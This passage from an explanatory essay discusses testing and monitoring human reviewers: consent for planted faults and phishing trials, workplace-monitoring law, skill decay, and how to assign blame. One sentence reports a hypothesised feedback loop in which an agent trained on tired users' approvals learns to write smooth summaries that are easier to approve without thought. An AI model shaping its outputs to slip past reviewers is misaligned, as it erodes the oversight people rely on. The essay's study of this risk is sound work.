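The researchers reasonably worried about asking for consent, because people may behave differently if they know when a test is coming. But they could have asked without giving a date. Linux's leaders might have agreed to receive some flawed patches during the following year, with one trusted maintainer ready to block them. If this had made everyone more careful that year, Linux would probably have benefited.

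Employees in the phishing trials were in roughly this position. They knew that their employer sent fake phishing emails but not when. UC San Diego Health also promised that the results would not affect anyone's job. In the six-week Swiss trial, an ethics board waived the usual requirement for consent because advance notice of the study might have changed how people behaved. The company explained the study to participants afterwards and gave them 60 days to withdraw, and 14 of the 4,554 did. Participants in the earlier 15-month trial neither gave individual consent nor received an explanation at the end.

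An ethics board's approval doesn't show that a test is acceptable. The University of Minnesota's board decided that the Linux study wasn't research on human subjects, and the board in San Diego reached the same conclusion about the phishing data. The important difference is that the healthcare workers already knew about the tests, which came from an employer responsible for the system the workers were protecting. The Linux maintainers had no such relationship with the researchers, and many people who work on Linux are volunteers.

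Telling people about a test in general terms may do little to reduce its accuracy, since knowing about the study made no clear difference to the *BMJ* reviewers in 1998. Some tests are still likely to go wrong. In the 15-month phishing trial, the company cancelled a fake email that imitated its chief executive because it caused too much confusion.

### Monitoring workers' attention

A planted fault tests one decision, but an employer could also monitor supervisors continuously. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that managers might reuse the data to judge performance. They also mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people have a reason to aim for it.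 For example, reviewers who know that the software counts requests for information can make more requests.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer usually can't justify such monitoring by asking for consent, because consent has to be free and an employee may not feel able to refuse. The employer therefore needs another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest in safety, and may collect only the data it needs for that purpose.

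People also need to know about the monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a man had lost his job after his employer read his private messages. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because the national courts hadn't established whether the employer had told him beforehand about the extent of the monitoring. Such notice doesn't have to include the date of each test. In the United States, private employers generally have more freedom to monitor work on their own systems, though some states, including New York, require notice.

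The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions from people's faces or voices at work, except for medical or safety reasons, but allows them to infer physical states such as fatigue. Langer and colleagues point out that the line is hard to draw, because fatigue may come from lack of sleep or be a symptom of depression. Boredom is also hard to classify. It may explain more missed faults than tiredness does, but using a camera to try to detect it looks a lot like inferring an emotion. An employer might rely on the safety exception, though that is easier to justify for a reactor operator than for someone who reviews job applications.

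An AI system that evaluates workers' performance can itself count as high-risk under the Act, in which case somebody has to supervise it too.

The experiments with programmers and radar watchers suggest that monitoring people's bodies may not reveal inattention. Planted faults intrude less on privacy and come closer to measuring what the employer needs to know.

### Loss of skill

A supervisor can also get worse at the job by doing it. Mitchell and colleagues sum up their extension of Bainbridge's argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and becomes less able to sense what a contract has left out. New employees may be worse off, because they never acquire the skill.

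Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent on the approvals of tired users, it may learn to write smooth summaries, which are even easier to approve without thinking.

The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence for agents is thin. Much of the evidence comes from developers' own accounts of losing concentration and from early research on related uses of AI, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. These differences may make adaptation harder, but they don't show that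 skill is declining.

A bank could test whether constant use of an AI erodes its loan reviewers' skill by randomly assigning them to two groups. One group would always work with the AI, and the other would spend a day a week assessing applications without it. Every three months, both groups would assess a set of applications unaided. If sensitivity (d′) fell in the first group but not in the second, constant use of the AI would be the likely cause.

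Random assignment matters here for the same reason as in the phishing data. If the heaviest users of an AI system score worst, the system may have reduced their skill, or the least skilled people may rely on it most.

The bank should also test both groups with the AI switched on. A reviewer may get worse at assessing a loan from scratch but remain good at spotting the AI's typical mistakes. Spotting mistakes matters more while the system is running, but reviewers need to assess loans from scratch when it fails altogether. Testing both skills would show which of them, if either, the weekly day of practice preserves.

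### Who has failed when a supervisor misses a fault

According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, a developer who approves a dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones is behaving much as the agent's design encourages. Employers more often focus on the person who approved the command than on the design.

Comparing people under the same conditions helps to decide between these views. If nearly every reviewer misses a fault, the cause is probably the display, the workload or the fault itself. If one reviewer repeatedly misses faults that colleagues on the same shift catch, that person may need training or a different job. At UC San Diego Health, punishing everyone who failed a phishing test would have meant punishing more than half the staff within eight months. But one employee failed every test, which the emails alone probably don't explain.

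Changing the system can prevent many more mistakes than training the people who fail. In the 15-month phishing trial, employees who saw a short warning above the fake emails that the message looked suspicious fell for 998 emails, compared with 2,994 in a group of about the same size without warnings. The company put these warnings only on its own test emails, so employees may have learned to recognise them as a sign of a test, and the benefit against real attacks could be smaller. Still, the warnings cut the number by two-thirds, while the training page in the same trial made things worse.

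How an employer uses the scores also affects what it finds out. When a bad score can end a career, people have reason to hide their weaknesses. The Air Force said that fear of failure had kept missile officers from identifying their weaknesses and working on them. Reviewers who face punishment for each missed fault can protect themselves by flagging almost everything, avoiding difficult work or sharing the answers. They may also keep quiet about real mistakes. In the same phishing trial, 6% of the people who fell for an email and saw no training page reported it immediately. Such a report can give the security team time to change a stolen password, but someone who expects punishment is less likely to make it.

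When the employer uses test scores to improve the job, reviewers benefit from explaining why they missed something. If a reviewer says "I never scroll down that far", the designer knows to move the warning higher on the page. The employer can encourage such explanations by showing managers only group results and letting each reviewer see their own.

Some people will stop taking a test seriously if it has no consequences. The warning email in the six-week phishing trial suggests that a mild consequence can help. Airports go further and stop screeners who fail a test from working until they have retrained, which is reasonable when a person is one of the last protections against a bomb. An employer could do the same for reviewers in dangerous jobs, as long as it relies on months of results and also uses the misses to improve the job.

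The Air Force disciplined the officers who had cheated, removed nine of their commanders for poor oversight and accepted the resignation of the head of the base. It also changed the tests, and only that measure altered the incentive for the next group of officers.
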